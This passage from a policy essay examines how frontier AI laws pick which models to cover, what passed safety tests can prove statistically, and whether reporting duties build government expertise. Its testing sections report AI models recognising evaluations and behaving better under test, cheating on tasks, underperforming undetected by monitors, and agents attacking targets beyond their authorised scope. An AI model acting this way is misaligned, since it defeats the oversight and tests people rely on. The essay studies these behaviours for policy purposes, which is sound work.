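However, 6 dangerous models would now go unexamined, and these would tend to be the small and efficient ones. Ansari points out that people can run compressed models on their own hardware, where a cloud company cannot monitor or stop them. A regulator with a decaying filter would thus keep finding dangerous models but begin to miss some of those that are hardest to control. So a filter needs some way to bring in models below the threshold, such as the European Commission's power to designate individual models. California's yearly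 review of its definitions is a slower remedy and does not single out a particular model.

### Other triggers

California's governor commissioned an expert report on frontier AI in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to start with what a rule is meant to achieve, then ask when they can measure a possible trigger for it, how easily, and whether outsiders can check the measurement. Outside checks matter because letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them, as an earlier New York AI policy did, may lead to widespread non-compliance. The report concludes that policymakers should not use training compute alone and that, if they use it at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter.

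Regulators could instead select models by capability, which is closer to what legislators worry about. For example, a law could cover models that score above a certain level on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. But the score does not exist before training, so a duty that depends on it cannot govern how the developer prepares for the run. Heim and Koessler add that a test may fail to reveal a capability the model has, and that companies can choose convenient tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if discovering a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. A compute threshold does not create this incentive, because the duty to investigate begins before anyone knows whether the model has dangerous capabilities.

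The number of users is some indication of how many people a failure could affect, but nobody can count them before release. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, may not know the number even afterwards. Counting users would also miss a model that helps a handful of people make a weapon.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the legal trigger on the company instead of the model. Their illustrative wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. These firms change more slowly than their models do, so legislators would need to revise the trigger less often. A spending trigger would also cover the developer of a model like o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding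 but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Their argument for this entity-based regulation goes beyond what triggers it. Some dangers come from how a company behaves rather than from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Banking regulators supervise whole banks for a similar reason, since a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

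The proposal's weakness is that it depends on dangerous models coming from big spenders. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general company-level thresholds for this reason, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with an influential model. Thresholds based on measures such as headcount can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only trying out AI. A threshold for spending on AI research excludes such companies but can still miss small developers like DeepSeek.

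| Trigger | Relation to danger | When officials can know it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Crude, and weaker as other methods add capability | Before training | Misses small, efficient models |
| Capability tests | Closer than compute, but hard to measure | During or after training | Misses abilities that the tests do not reveal |
| Number of users | Shows how widely harm could spread | After release | Misses a dangerous model with few users |
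| Company revenue or headcount | Weak | Before a particular model exists | Includes large firms that barely use AI; misses small developers |
| Spending on AI research | Indirect, through the developer's resources | Before a particular model exists | Misses a dangerous model from a low-spending developer |

Legislators can combine triggers. If a law applies only to developers that meet two conditions, it covers fewer harmless models but can miss more of the dangerous ones. If meeting either condition is enough, the reverse happens. To protect small companies, the state laws reserve their heavier duties for developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, even though this misses more of the dangerous models.

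### Is 10^25 still the frontier?

In October 2026, a dispute began in Washington over how high to set the compute threshold. Anthropic had privately shown lawmakers a draft federal bill that would require developers to test their most powerful models and submit to independent evaluation. Under the bill, the government could also ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, CNA reports. David Sacks, a technology investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, objected on X that the bill treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He argued that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

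Sacks is probably right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier. Heim and Koessler placed the mid-2024 frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, the range was 1.6 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 by mid-2026. Because chips have become cheaper, a run of 10^25 operations should now cost roughly $3.5 million, which many start-ups can afford.

It does not follow that the line is too low. Heim and Koessler describe three options. A threshold above the frontier covers only models whose capabilities nobody has yet seen. One at the frontier also lets officials check what companies claim about their best current models. One below the frontier leaves a margin of safety but leads to more unnecessary examinations. The right threshold also depends on training efficiency. If efficiency tripled each year, 10^25 operations in 2026 would produce the same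 capability as 9 × 10^25 did in 2024. A legislator who thought 10^26 was the right threshold in 2024 would then need a line close to the one Sacks criticises to cover the same level of capability now.

Sacks's warning about start-ups depends on the rest of the definition. Anthropic says the bill follows a policy framework the company published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework's rules apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If the draft keeps this condition, a start-up could cross the 10^25 compute threshold and remain exempt until it passed one of those financial limits. The bill would then burden few of the companies Sacks wants to protect, but it would also exempt a small company that had built a dangerous model.

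## What does a passed safety test show?

Whichever trigger a legislature chooses, companies that meet it must test their models or at least disclose whether they did. A model usually passes when testers look for something dangerous and don't find it. A pass is more reassuring if the testers looked hard and a dangerous model would have done worse.

### A lower bound on capability

When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different instructions, other tools or more attempts. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

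Their best example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A later project gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools that help a model work through a task. It then exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts, so the original score was far below what the model could do.

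For misuse, testers only have to find more of what a model can do than an attacker could. A developer can help by giving testers a version without safety training, or by letting them fine-tune the model, while the public gets only monitored access. Testers lose this advantage if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, and testers who can outdo an amateur may not outdo a state. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable standard for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester brought out.

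The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attacks they run and which tools the model can use. A team that finds no risk has therefore not shown that the risk is low.

### What a thousand clean runs rule out

Suppose the testers settle on one procedure and run it *n* times without a failure. If each run fails with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of a completely clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

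(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.3 per cent. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 30,000 times in ten million uses. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot distinguish these cases.

Kaur (2026), a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, applied this reasoning to eight public test suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. One suite, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests. A model that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of one in 174. A model that failed once in 1,000 requests would pass them all about 59 per cent of the time. Testers would need 2,995 requests to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and the largest of the eight suites had 2,100.

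The runs are often not independent, because test designers write many prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 294 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.3 to about 1 per cent.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another test suite against 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is weak evidence about malicious users, whose requests may look much more like the test prompts, and no large public collection of real attacks exists to check. Single-prompt tests may also miss harm that develops over a conversation, a problem Anthropic raised in a November paper, according to Business Standard's *As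 AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

### How far a pass should change a belief

To say how likely a model is to be dangerous after a pass, one also needs to know how likely it was beforehand and how often dangerous models pass. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that safe models pass 95 per cent of the time. The table compares a test that 40 per cent of dangerous models pass with one that 90 per cent of them pass. (All of these rates are invented.)

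| Models | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any test | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Pass the first test | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Fail the first test | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Pass the second test | 180 | 760 | 19% |
| Fail the second test | 20 | 40 | 33% |

A pass on the first test roughly halves the probability that a model is dangerous, while a pass on the second hardly changes it. Safe models do equally well on both, so a developer cannot show that a test is informative by pointing out that safe models pass it. The second test catches 20 dangerous models, compared with 120 for the first, and two thirds of the models that fail the second test are harmless.

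A good safety test can stop detecting dangerous models if they learn to recognise it and behave well until it is over.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In a study published on November 3, 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six OpenAI models did this in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

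Anthropic has also looked for signs in a model's internal activity of suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In the system cards it published alongside new models in June, Anthropic called the rates for Mythos 5 significant and "not always verbalized", and said that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near American levels within a few months.

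These rates depend heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studied fifteen models, and for eleven of them the rate stayed below 5 per cent in every condition. Counting written mentions also misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it.

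A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in staged situations. The literature review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which this had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Anthropic thought the effects on Claude Opus 4.8 were modest.

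A newer Anthropic model reacted more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and openly tentative experiment in which Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. A model that cheats in 34 per cent of runs has a 1.6 per cent chance of completing ten independent runs without cheating, compared with 48 per cent for a model that cheats in 7 per cent. If Fable 5.2 reacts the same way when it works out for itself that it is being tested, it would pass a ten-run test about half the time.

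Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite effect. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test measured whether a model respects warnings. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they identified this purpose, but in only 22.8 per cent when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, which gave them reason to distrust the warnings. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly treats awareness of being tested as a source of error in both directions.

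Nobody has shown that awareness of being tested raises the pass rate of dangerous models from 40 to 90 per cent, or by any other fixed amount, but it does make the pass rate hard to know. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Developers also cannot count on catching a model that fails on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without monitors noticing, although it had been told to do so.

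### The evidential ceiling

Kaur's paper also asks how much a clean record could ever prove. It compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the first, the model produces harmful output at an unacceptable rate *p*. Under the second, it does so at an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. A clean record over *n* prompts multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

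The evidential ceiling is the most that a single result can shift those odds within a feasible testing budget.

A clean record on 520 prompts is strong evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones. In this example, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77, and someone who began with a 20 per cent probability (odds of 1 to 4) that the model was unacceptable should lower it to about 16 per cent. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, Λ is about 0.07 and the probability falls below 2 per cent.

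Turning the formula around gives the number of clean prompts needed to reduce the odds to a chosen fraction τ:

n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Clean prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that a model is dangerous, and thinks that releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. That regulator needs test results that cut the odds of danger a hundredfold. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. Within that limit, a test with no failures cannot even halve the odds if the failure rate that counts as unacceptable is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, developers would need some other kind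 of evidence.

The result holds if the trials are roughly independent, the budget is limited, and the rule for scoring an answer as harmful stays the same. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers raises the measured harm rate and can make a test informative again. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or nuclear weapons falls below the line, since nobody has reliable figures for it. The harm rates in the audit of the eight suites are assumptions. The underlying mathematics dates from 1983.

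Skilled attackers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an expert's campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds by less than a factor of nine. Developers who advertise how often their red team breaks into models are therefore giving readers too little information, because readers need separate success rates for dangerous and acceptable models. Estimating the rate for dangerous models requires testing the procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur points out that evaluation awareness undermines this check, since the new model may recognise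 the test and hide a capability that the reference model revealed.

### Why an AI test is unlike a crash test

Car regulators also rely on tests, and they can learn a good deal from a few crashes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a theory of which factors cause the damage. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what makes a language model refuse a request, so when a model passes a test, they cannot say which untested requests it would also refuse.

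Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark, wrote each in 20 versions with the same meaning and gave them to 11 models. Some versions differed by only a few characters, such as capital letters. Another model judged all 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 per cent across versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20 per cent. For example, models that refused to explain how to smuggle cocaine sometimes complied after a small change in wording.

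The models were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how fragile a 2026 frontier model's refusals are. But the argument about causes does not depend on those scores. Without a theory of what causes refusals, statistics can support a prediction about more prompts from the same pool, but not about a new kind of attack.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that approval based on benchmarks will certify unsafe systems. They want regulators to require human oversight and audits of real outputs in high-risk uses, and warnings to users elsewhere. This is a good reason not to approve models for sale based on a test score. The state laws and the EU AI Act don't approve models this way, so the objection is weaker against a requirement to run tests and report the results.

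### A failed test as an alarm

Defenders of mandatory testing can accept nearly all of this. In the first example above, a pass lowered the probability of danger from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but a failure raised it to 75 per cent. Testing can be worth requiring because a failure is evidence of danger. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who doubt that tests can establish safety, write that testing can "indicate the latest point at which action must be taken".

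The reply works best for capabilities. If a model breaks into a well-defended network in a test, it can break into that network, however many other runs are clean. Failures in tests of behaviour are harder to interpret. For instance, a regulator relying on Hsu and Arnesen's test would have thought all six models more careless than they were in comparable real use. A single failure may also be weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a model at that rate should fail about five times in 520 runs, so just one failure is evidence that the model's rate is lower.

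GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test of the reply. Before the release, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework required safeguards for such a model even inside the company. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies, monitored all its work with tools and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. The finding led to precautions that a clean result would not have triggered, and the company still released the model.

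OpenAI had also built a test of whether a model stays within the limits of its task, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and that Astra did so in 0 per cent. But in a minority of runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, Astra pursued targets outside its task even when the institute had made the limits explicit. Some of these actions were simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it trusts. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* summarises the finding.

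Both results can be right. Even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, and the two tests probably put the model in different situations. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have been wrong about how Astra behaves in the institute's tests. OpenAI now warns in its system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

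The case partly supports the defenders. The warning came because a second organisation ran a different test, which the American state laws would not have guaranteed. A developer that wants to avoid bad news can also meet a general duty to test by choosing tests that its model is likely to pass.

### Declaring and justifying the assumptions

One proposal addresses this problem by regulating the argument that connects a test to a claim of safety. In a second paper, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one, and have outside experts review the justifications. For a model that already exists, they list three:

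1. The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that fails the test task could not succeed at the real, dangerous one.
3. The testers have brought out the model's full abilities, or at least as much as an attacker could.

A developer that uses today's tests to argue that its next model will be safe must make further assumptions. For example, it must assume that milder warning signs will appear before the dangerous capability, and early enough for someone to notice them and stop.

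Under this rule, a developer relying on GPT-4 Turbo's 5 per cent score in CyberSecEval 2 would have had to explain why no better scaffolding could raise it, and a reviewer could have asked for another attempt. Kaur proposes a statistical version, in which developers would report the number of independent trials, the number of failures, and how often the procedure succeeds against a model known to be dangerous. In nine published documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both failures and trials.

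Publishing the assumptions would have few drawbacks, provided developers withheld any that might alert attackers to a new threat. However, Barnett and Thiergart also want development to stop when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They believe that many of the assumptions cannot be justified well at present, particularly for models acting on their own, so this requirement could halt frontier development. A legislature could require disclosure without adopting it. The state laws already require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, which could include a list of assumptions.

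Something similar began voluntarily in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Another assessor, the research group Transluce, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo plans to publish its methods and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely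 because a finding is unfavourable.

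## Do the requirements build state capacity?

Outside assessors began examining OpenAI's safety claims in November 2026 under agreements that the company signed voluntarily. A government that wants to check such claims whether or not the company agrees needs state capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, access, legal powers and routines to understand a problem and act on it. Defenders of imperfect rules argue that the rules help build this capacity. So far the rules have built it slowly, and funding and hiring have mattered at least as much as the legal requirements.

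### From a duty to an expert office

Toner and Fist, two policy researchers in Washington, made an early version of the argument after running workshops on how to regulate frontier AI. They thought it premature to prescribe particular safety tests, because there was no agreed set of tests and regulatory agencies knew too little about AI. They considered a registry of large models more realistic. Developers would report facts such as a model's training compute and test results, and the office that kept the registry could act as a "seed crystal" for a larger regulator.

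A law that obliges developers to report starts to build state capacity almost automatically, because some office has to receive the reports. That office needs people to read them and a secure way to take them in, since a filing may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Reading many filings teaches the staff what a normal one looks like. After reading twenty risk assessments from five companies, an official has a fair idea whether a missing test is routine or alarming, which a single assessment would not reveal. If the law also lets the office demand documents or test a model, its staff no longer have to rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

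Each step can fail. A legislature may require reports without funding staff to handle them, or the reports may be too rare or too vague for anyone to learn much from them. The office may also have no right to ask follow-up questions.

Headcount and budget are the easiest signs of progress to measure, but they show only what a government has put in. The number of technical staff and their access to models are better indicators of what the office can do. It is even stronger evidence if officials have used one of their powers or found a problem that the developer missed or left out.

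### What outlived the American order

The reporting duties in Biden's Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, which gave officials little time to develop a routine. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order.

The reporting duty ended, but the department's testing unit, the US AI Safety Institute, survived. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By June 2026, according to CSIS, CAISI had pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The three newer agreements came after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.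 When the administration, which had promised deregulation, decided it wanted to examine models, it already had a unit that could do so.

This only partly fits the seed-crystal argument. CAISI shows that a small office can become useful to a government that would never have founded it. But its access came from voluntary agreements, so little of that access can be credited to the reporting duty. The White House also kept control of the office, and in 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports.

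Some of the expertise moved elsewhere. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, was one of the four outside experts who advised California on its AI laws in autumn 2026.

### The European AI Office

The European Union, by contrast, passed a law first and then hired people to enforce it. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office spent the two years in between preparing. One of the office's units, A3, handles the most capable models.

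Unit A3 has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), though other reports put the number between 35 and 38. The whole AI Office has about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which attributes slow recruitment to the EU's fixed pay scales. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, more than four times the present number.

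Unit A3 also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on reporting by Politico, says the head of the whole AI Office ran the unit in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to head the unit. He is a long-serving official who has a doctorate in neuroscience and has worked largely in telecoms policy, but he has no direct experience of AI safety.

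His unit has strong powers on paper. If the Commission has serious grounds to suspect a systemic risk, it can demand information and access to a model, order safeguards, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. Officials may also interview company staff during an investigation, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

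The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked about the security of models, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

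The second set of requests is the best example so far of a legal power replacing voluntary cooperation. These companies had stayed away from the AI Office's informal talks, and the Office could then ask them formally. It is less certain how firmly the requests bound the companies. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a simple request about an AI system, such as a finished product. But these requests concerned the underlying models, which the Act covers in a separate provision, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding.

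If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, which would require much more expertise from its staff than sending a letter. With about 36 people, it cannot evaluate everything. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology has warned the Commission not to spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control just because they make headlines.

### California and Illinois

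The incident reports that SB 53 requires go to an existing agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. Large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

Cal OES had not yet released its reporting system when Mondaq published an early guide for company lawyers, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, so the guide referred them to interim contact details. The agency has since opened a secure portal for both kinds of filing, which it describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

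According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor proposed giving Cal OES two posts and $618,000 a year for SB 53, out of a total of 1,914 posts and $3 billion. The same proposal included three posts and $668,000 to help local governments plan for household pets in evacuations. The state Department of Justice, whose attorney general enforces SB 53, would get eight posts and $2.2 million. Legislators had passed the law without an estimate of its cost to Cal OES, because late amendments came after the fiscal analysis.

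Two people may be enough to read the filings. If the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan place at the frontier all reported quarterly, Cal OES would receive 20 to 40 summaries a year. Checking the claims in them would take more work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they claim. The proposed budget pays for handling the disclosures but not for verifying them. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system.

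Cal OES may not learn much from incidents either, because the law sets a high bar for which ones must be reported. Campaigners want that bar lowered to cover more events like the hackings of summer 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But from 2027 Cal OES must produce a report on the incidents reported to it (CalMatters, 2025), so its staff will have to compare them.

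Even so, a small office can influence policy. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered Cal OES and the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the AI safety laws, and the state published the results two months later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) credits the Government Operations Agency with the report and says the agency consulted Cal OES and the four outside experts. It is hard to tell how much Cal OES contributed from its first months of filings. But it had hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford.

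Illinois's law takes effect only in 2027, so it has no record to judge yet. Its annual audits may build much of the practical expertise in private audit firms rather than in the state government, because officials who only read the auditors' reports will learn less than the people who inspected the documents. California is also preparing to rely on outsiders, under a new law on independent verification organisations.

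### Britain's expertise without a mandate

The United Kingdom is the hardest case for defenders of mandates to explain. No statute there requires frontier developers to report to the AI Security Institute or let it test their models, yet the institute has probably demonstrated more technical competence than any of the other bodies.

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government founded in 2023 with £100 million. By 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff, about three times the entire staff of unit A3. It hired from organisations that already had the expertise. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute also provides the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so it helps summarise the evidence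 for other governments.

Its tests of GPT-6 Astra caught the model going outside its task, which OpenAI's own evaluation had missed, so they meet the most demanding of the measures above. That finding required people who could design a good test and a company willing to let them run it, and no duty to report produced it.

| Body | Duty on developers | Staff | Access to models | What officials have done |
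|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, unit A3 | Yes | About 36 | Can demand it since August 2026 | Sent formal requests for information |
| Cal OES | Yes | Two posts proposed | None under SB 53 | Opened a portal for reports; advised on new law |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Voluntary | Tested models and published findings |

Technical expertise in these cases follows funding and recruitment. A legislature that wanted only expertise could hire experts without imposing a reporting duty, as Britain did. Defenders of a mandate therefore cannot credit it with everything its office later learns, since the same budget might have bought the same knowledge without the mandate.

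They can still argue that a mandate makes the spending more likely. Britain chose to pay for an institute, but a government with no reporting duty to administer can easily choose not to. California's two posts are in the budget because someone has to receive the filings under SB 53, and Europe's unit exists to enforce the AI Act. A statutory office is also harder to close than one that depends on a minister's support. The evidence for this is thin, though. CAISI survived a change of president without a reporting duty to justify it, and unit A3 went about eighteen months without a permanent head despite Europe's mandate.

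Britain may also benefit from other countries' laws. A developer that already has to evaluate its models for the EU gives up less by letting the British government test them, and a company that fears stricter rules has a reason to look cooperative. Nobody has measured how large these effects are. If they are large, the British approach would work less well if no government had imposed any duties.

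### What a volunteer can withhold

A voluntary arrangement works only with companies that want to take part. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the AI Act's obligations still apply to it. The companies that skipped informal talks with the AI Office received formal requests. A British official in the same position could ask again or complain in public.

Even a cooperative company decides which models to share, when to share them, and which safeguards to switch off. It has little reason to volunteer an internal model that frightened its own staff, or documents that show what managers knew. European regulators have the power to interview employees, but an agreement that the company can leave provides no equivalent power.

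The terms can also limit what an evaluator may say. Beth Barnes, who heads the American evaluator METR, has said that she would not call its earlier work meaningful oversight, partly because METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no formal authorisation to alert anyone if a model seemed dangerous. Critics add that evaluators soften their public statements for fear of losing access to models. Their evidence comes mainly from unnamed insiders, and the British institute's publication of an awkward result about Astra is evidence that this is not a general rule. But even an evaluator that reports honestly on every test it runs may never get access to the model that most needs testing.

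Legal access would solve only part of this problem. Developers know their models best, so a regulator will still need their help to run a model with the right tools or to understand an unfamiliar safeguard. Toner and Fist's workshops to design rules for the industry had technical contributors from Microsoft and OpenAI. Officials with legal powers can at least insist when a company stops helping, if they know what to ask for. Europe has such powers but still needs more experts. Britain's experts rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

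### Staff who move between evaluators and laboratories

Britain's hiring shows why critics doubt the independence of public evaluators. People who worked at the same laboratories may share blind spots, and an official who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. Staff also move to developers. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, has joined OpenAI.

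A reporting duty does not stop government staff from leaving for the companies they regulate. It may speed up their departure, because someone who has read every company's risk assessments becomes valuable to each of them. The usual reply is that expertise is scarce, and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise and lose staff to it. Governments that avoid hiring from industry can end up with less expertise. The head of Unit A3 has never worked at an AI laboratory, but he also had to learn about AI safety on the job.

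Governments can manage the conflict in other ways, for example by keeping officials from evaluating a former employer or from joining a developer immediately after assessing it. California has passed a law that creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. However, staffing rules like these is harder than writing them. If the state employs two people and one leaves for a developer, it loses half its team.

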